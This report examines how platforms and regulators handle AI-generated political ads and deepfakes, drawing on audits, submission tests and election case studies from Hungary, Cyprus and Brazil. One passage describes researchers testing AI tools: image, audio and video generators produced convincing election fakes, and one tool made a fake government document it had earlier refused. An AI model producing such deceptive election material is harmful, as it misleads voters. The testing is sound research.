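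The rules did not require Meta or Google to stop selling political ads, but both stopped around the time the rules took effect. Google announced its decision in November 2024, complaining that the definition of political advertising was too broad and that reliable information about local elections was hard to get. Meta announced its decision in July 2025 and called the requirements unworkable.

The two companies' objection to the definition was reasonable. It includes messages designed to influence legislation, so a charity's ad about a farming bill could count, and a platform would have to spot it among millions of others in 24 languages. But political ads bring in a small share of either company's revenue, which made it easier to call the market unworkable and leave. If they had wanted to stay, they could have offered political ads with hardly any targeting.

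Like TikTok's ban, the withdrawal favours politicians who already have large followings and leaves unpaid deepfakes untouched. Some political ads have got through anyway.

The EU's AI Act regulates the content itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has required anyone who makes a deepfake with AI in a professional capacity to disclose that the material is artificial. For obvious satire, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work, which avoids the problem Mendez objected to. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Almost any campaign that proofreads its leaflets should qualify for that exception. The Act does not require disclosure from a supporter who makes a deepfake at home for fun.

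AI developers have a separate duty to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving tools already on the market more time to comply. By August 2026 Anthropic had published details of a watermark for Claude's text. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *deepfakes*, calls the Act "aimed at a threat that never really materialized" and expects the burden to fall mostly on honest users. He may well be right about the burden for political ads, because a sponsor with something to hide can use an open-weight model that adds no mark.

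### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea went further than the EU or any US state. Since January 2024, its election law has banned realistic AI-generated video, images and sound for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. The ban applies even if the material is labeled or the person shown has consented. Before those 90 days, campaigns may use such material if they label it. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $35,000.

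The ban avoids some of the problems that led a court to strike down California's law. It applies to flattering and hostile deepfakes alike, and doesn't depend on whether a video is likely to lose a candidate votes. But it also covers plenty of harmless material. In 2022 Yoon Suk Yeol campaigned for president with an openly artificial double of himself that answered voters' questions, which would now be a crime in the last three months before an election. So would an ad like Jesse Jackson Jr.'s, in which AI restored the weakened voice of a real supporter. The election commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in the ban's first three weeks.

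## Tests of whether platforms enforce their rules

Researchers test enforcement in three main ways. In an audit, they search a platform's records for ads that should not have run. In a submission test, they submit rule-breaking ads to the platform and cancel any it approves before voters can see them. In a generator test, they ask AI tools for deceptive election material and record which tools refuse. Most audits and submission tests measure whether a platform recognises political ads or false claims about voting, and provide little evidence about whether it recognises AI-generated content.

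### Undeclared political ads on Facebook

The largest audit, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), predates today's AI tools. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads that 215,030 advertisers ran between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook required sponsors to declare political ads and used software to look for undeclared ones.

Facebook labelled 72,678 undeclared ads as political within 14 days of their first appearance. The researchers checked 300 of the American ads by hand and judged that 55% were not political. Facebook also missed 116,963 undeclared ads from parties, candidates and other obviously political advertisers. If the 55% error rate held worldwide, Facebook found about 22% of the undeclared political ads.

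Facebook's overall record was better, because most political advertisers declared their ads themselves. In the United States, missed ads made up less than 1% of all political ads from these advertisers, but in the country where enforcement was worst, the figure was 45%. The audit couldn't count ads that Facebook had blocked before they ran.

Facebook's temporary pause on political ads in the United States after the November 2020 election gave an early indication of how a ban might work. During the pause, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

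### Scams among Meta's top political advertisers

Some sponsors pass a platform's identity check and then break its other rules. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* examined the biggest spenders on US political ads on Meta in spring and early summer 2025 and identified 63 as scams. These 63 advertisers had run more than 150,600 ads and spent $49 million over the lifetime of their accounts. Some of the ads used deepfakes of politicians, including Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, to promote government payments that didn't exist.

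These advertisers wanted people's money or personal details, not their votes. But their ads counted as political, so they were supposed to go through the checks Meta introduced to protect elections, which require official ID and a US mailing address.

Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, but 30 were still advertising at the end of September. Six accounts had each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled or deleted them. One advertiser used deepfakes of Trump and Elon Musk to promote a fake $5,000 cheque, and the investigators found no AI disclosure on them. Meta replied that it prohibits deceptive ads and keeps investing in detection because scammers "constantly evolve their tactics", according to The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says*. The investigators looked only at top spenders, so their results don't show what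 share of all political advertisers run scams.

### Political ads in the EU after the withdrawal

Meta and Google's withdrawal from the European market for political ads removed most of them. In *The Houdini Ads* (2025), Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues found that most of Hungary's big political advertisers had stopped advertising or made their ads much less political. One exception was the National Resistance Movement, a group aligned with Fidesz, then the governing party. In the eight weeks after 10 October 2025, the group launched 76 Facebook ads for eight AI-generated videos, including one that showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket.

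Meta removed 47 of the 76 ads (62%), but only 29 of them before they had run for a week. The group's most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, while an AI-generated video that the group didn't advertise had 28,000. The videos may have differed in appeal, but a thousandfold gap suggests that paying for distribution mattered greatly. An effective ad ban would therefore deprive such a group of most of its audience.

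By late March 2026 the group had launched 183 ads, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, many only after they had reached a large audience.

In *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues followed four anonymous Facebook pages before Hungary's April 2026 election. The pages ran 662 ads for AI-generated videos in one constituency with about 76,000 voters. Two of the pages posed as supporters of small opposition parties, which denied any connection. One page had an ad running every day for 50 days, although Meta eventually classed all 121 of its ads as political. Meta removed one of the 70 ads that the busiest page launched in January, and 240 of the 309 it launched in February and March.

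Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, reported 1,739 items to Meta, which removed 73% of them, including 61% of the reported ads. Meta typically responded within a day, and within two hours on election day. Google removed none of the 15 ads that the institute reported to it and sent no written reply, although Meta had removed nearly identical ads.

Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, describes a search by two researchers for political ads, whether or not they used AI, that named any of the 753 candidates in Cyprus's May 2026 election or their parties. They found at least 2,457 on Meta and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019. Meta had removed less than 1% of the ads found on its platform while they were active, and TikTok had removed one ad in 220 days. After the researchers met the companies, 687 takedown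 notices appeared on Meta within 30 hours, and TikTok removed 631 ads within five days. Meta didn't respond to Carolan's request for comment.

Google did much better in Cyprus, where the researchers found only one offending advertiser, with 15 ads. They credit Google's identity checks on advertiser accounts. Those checks would help less in a case like Hungary's, where the ads Google left up promoted a government campaign, because a government has no need to hide its identity.

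### Test ads submitted for approval

Results of submission tests have varied widely. The 2022 results below come from The Media Leader's *TikTok and Facebook 'fail to detect election misinformation ads'*, and the 2024 US figures come from Philstar's *TikTok, Facebook approve ads with US election disinformation, study says* (2024). The figures for India, Ireland and the United Kingdom come from Global Witness, the campaign group behind most of these tests.

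| Test | Rule-breaking ads that the platform approved |
|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | Facebook 100%, YouTube 100% |
| United States, 2022 | TikTok 90%, Facebook 20% in English and 50% in Spanish, YouTube none |
| India, 2024 | YouTube 100% |
| Ireland, 2024 | TikTok all, YouTube 2 of 16 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | TikTok none, YouTube none |
| United States, 2024 | TikTok 4 of 8, Facebook 1 of 8 |
| Brazil, 2026 | Facebook 8 of 14 |

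YouTube approved every test ad in Brazil and none in the United States in the same year, so its systems could evidently catch such ads but did not do so everywhere. Global Witness found in 2024 that the companies, especially Facebook, had improved their moderation since 2022, according to Newsday. The later test used only eight ads, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes the most recent test, conducted on Facebook before that October's presidential election. Researchers in London submitted 14 ads containing false claims and one neutral ad, all in Portuguese, from an account that had not verified its identity. Facebook accepted eight of the false ads. It held the other six and the neutral ad because they appeared to be political and the account was unverified. It rejected none for being false, so the test can't show whether Facebook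 would have accepted those six from a verified sponsor. With 14 ads, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Meta did not reply to Amnesty before publication.

An ad that passes the first review might still not run. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it had wrongly approved four ads "during the first stage of moderation" but that they never appeared on the platform. This objection is reasonable because researchers cancel their ads before a later check could catch them. But the 887 ads in Cyprus did run, so TikTok's later checks also miss many ads.

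### Requests for fake election material

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and October 2026. Six chatbots consistently declined to support false claims about voting, even under pressure, though their rebuttals contained some factual mistakes. But every tool the researchers asked for images, audio or video produced convincing fakes.

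Some tools made most of what the researchers requested but left out the most incriminating detail. Ahmed considers this a weak safeguard because users can easily reverse it. When the researchers repeated their image requests in October, Meta AI produced a fake government document that it had refused to make in April. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, although Google uses an invisible one. ChatGPT had improved, answering requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures.

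Ahmed shows that the safeguards can fail but doesn't say how often each tool complied with requests. An older test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, found that leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases in 2024. The two tests used different tools and requests, so comparing them can't show whether safeguards have improved overall.

### Why rule-breaking ads get through

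People often disagree about what is political. Using Facebook's own definition, Le Pochat and colleagues' three reviewers could not agree on 69 of the 300 ads Facebook had flagged. Many of these concerned social issues, and others mentioned politics only in passing, such as a house listing with a candidate's sign in the yard. But ambiguity can't explain all of the platforms' decisions in Hungary. The National Resistance Movement ran one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classed 21 as political and nine as not. Google filed some political ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles".

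Platforms also rely on sponsors to declare their use of AI. Before Canada's 2025 election, Meta's rule requiring this did not stop scammers from using deepfakes of Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre to promote investment scams. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* criticized the rule for depending on "scammers' honesty".

If a sponsor doesn't disclose its use of AI, a platform can look for provenance metadata, the record in a file of how it was made or edited. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* points out that short posts and videos on social media often lack both metadata and watermarks. The platform then has to rely on detectors, which make mistakes. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated material, even when they had generated it themselves. Voters and journalists are likely to ask chatbots whether material is AI-generated, although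 chatbots are not specialised detectors.

Some paid persuasion bypasses platforms' ad systems. Liberties describes attempts in Hungary to pay small influencers for political posts on TikTok. TikTok's rules treat such deals as banned political advertising, but the money goes directly to the influencer, so the post looks like an unpaid one. Few cases are publicly known, which could mean that TikTok enforces the rule well or that outsiders can't see what happens on the platform.

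AI developers also have difficulty enforcing their rules on text, because they can't see where it will end up. A persuasive letter about hospital funding looks the same whether the user is a student, a novelist or a campaign that the developer's terms exclude. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. According to Ahmed, the stories looked authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish some of them. OpenAI couldn't have cut off the operatives' access if they had used an open-weight model on their own computers.

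Stricter checks would slow down honest advertisers too, which gives Meta a stronger motive for tolerating bad ads than the money those ads bring in. The Tech Transparency Project cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which current and former employees said Meta was reluctant to put obstacles in the way of ad buyers. Critics often blame advertising revenue, which made up 98% of Meta's income in early 2026, according to Amnesty International. But the scammers' $49 million is only about 0.03% of the more than $160 billion that Meta's ad business earned in 2024, and Meta gave up political ads in the EU altogether.

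A shortage of reviewers may also contribute to the problem, especially in smaller markets. Facebook's miss rate was far higher in some countries than in the United States, and Hungarian researchers recorded no activity from Meta at weekends. None of these tests measured whether Meta's switch from fact-checkers to user notes affected how it reviews ads.

Finally, platforms often act after the sponsor has already got the exposure it paid for, when removing an ad adds to the public record but barely reduces the ad's influence. Le Pochat and colleagues counted 55,148 ads that Facebook flagged only after they had run for over a week or for their full planned duration. In Hungary, a profile that used a Russian businessman's photograph and was created 13 days before the election ran at least 34 ads. They cost about €5,000 and reached at least 6.8 million users before Meta removed many of them, according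 to Liberties.

### How failures multiply

Suppose sponsors submit 1,000 deceptive AI-generated ads to a platform without declaring them as political or AI-made. The platform recognises 70% as political, which leaves 700. It recognises half of those as AI-made, which leaves 350, and acts on 60% of these in time. It therefore stops 210 ads, or 21%, and the other 790 reach their audience:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21

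These percentages are made up, and the second is especially hard for outsiders to measure. The table shows how much the platform would gain by improving each stage.

| Scenario | Recognised as political | Recognised as AI-made | Acted on in time | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| Finds every political ad | 100% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Always acts in time | 70% | 50% | 100% | 35% |
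| Finds every AI-made ad | 70% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| Reaches 90% at every stage | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Even a perfect AI detector would leave more than half of the ads running. The calculation assumes that each percentage applies to the ads remaining after the previous stage. If the ads that are easiest to recognise as political are also the easiest to recognise as AI-made, the platform will catch somewhat more ads than calculated.

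A platform will do worse if it judges every version of an ad separately, as Meta seems to have done in Hungary. Suppose it stops 73% of individual ads, as in the last row, and a sponsor runs five versions of the same ad. If each decision is independent, the chance of stopping all five is only about 21% (0.73^5). But the chance of catching at least one is 99.9%, so a platform that used the first ad it caught to find the other four would stop nearly all of them.

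### Lawful ads removed by mistake

Aggressive enforcement also catches ads that break no rules. If Facebook's error rate in the United States held everywhere, it wrongly took down about 67,000 ads during Le Pochat and colleagues' study. Of the 166 mistakes in their sample, 73 were ads for commercial products or services, and 24 concerned COVID-19. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a Ford dealership in Las Vegas that invited people to look at its new cars.

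When Meta wrongly classes an ad as political, an American advertiser can still run it by verifying its identity and declaring the ad political. Meta no longer accepts political ads in the EU, so a charity whose health campaign is misclassified there can't run it unless Meta reverses the decision.

AI detection could create many more mistakes, because most ads contain no deceptive AI. Suppose a platform screens a million ads, of which 20,000 are deepfakes, with a detector that misses a third of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 10% of the other ads. These are roughly the error rates of the image detector that the University of Washington researchers used on candidates' posts. The platform would flag about 13,000 deepfakes and 98,000 ordinary ads. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would still leave 9,800 ads wrongly flagged, some of them from candidates who may not have time to appeal.

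Removing whole pages is riskier still. Voltsichina and colleagues describe three Facebook pages that published unlabelled AI videos of politicians. Meta's policy called for labels, but the company removed two of the pages and left the third alone. MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) reports that a page affiliated with a political party disappeared during the campaign after mass reports. If enough complaints can bring down a page, rival parties have a reason to organise them.

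### What the proposed remedies would fix

The most promising change is to act against advertisers instead of individual ads. In Cyprus, one candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations, while Google's account checks kept nearly all political advertisers out. Stronger checks would also make it harder to run anonymous campaigns. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* identified five such campaigns with more than 450 ads in total, including one that spread made-up opinion polls just before the vote. But a verified sponsor can still be dishonest, and wrongly suspending a candidate's account silences them more than wrongly removing one ad. Platforms could reduce the risk of wrongful suspensions by matching copies of the same video, which would also have prevented Meta's inconsistent decisions on the 30 versions of one video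 in Hungary.

Le Pochat and Edelson want the law to make platforms publish data on all digital ads, political or not. Undeclared political ads that Facebook misses disappear from its public archive when they stop running. Google deleted seven years of European political ad records when it left the market, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025). Full records would let outsiders find more enforcement failures, but they wouldn't stop an ad before people saw it.

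Direct contact between researchers and platforms speeds up removals, as it did in Cyprus. EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, found it much faster than the usual reporting channels. But it shouldn't depend on academics working partly in their own time. Hungary had no working national authority to enforce the EU's political ad law during its campaign, so sponsors who broke the law faced little risk of punishment. Liberties wants every member state to appoint such an authority. It also suggests a public register of paid influencer posts, which would help identify deals that ad libraries miss, if influencers report them.

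Ahmed recommends that AI tools refuse some requests outright and apply the same safeguards in every version of a product. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons shows that a company can fix some of these problems within months, but it also frustrates people who need realistic pictures for legitimate reasons, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on fake news. A California law now requires companies to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. Chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images after the law took effect, but it could help if platforms preserve the data and read it automatically.

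*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* proposes that campaigns report what they spend on AI. These reports would reveal some of the routine uses that deepfake laws do not cover.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of timing. Holding every new political ad until a person had reviewed it would prevent many of the late removals in Hungary and Cyprus. But a candidate who is falsely attacked on the Friday before an election needs to reply by Saturday, and a two-day wait for review would delay the reply as well as the next attack.
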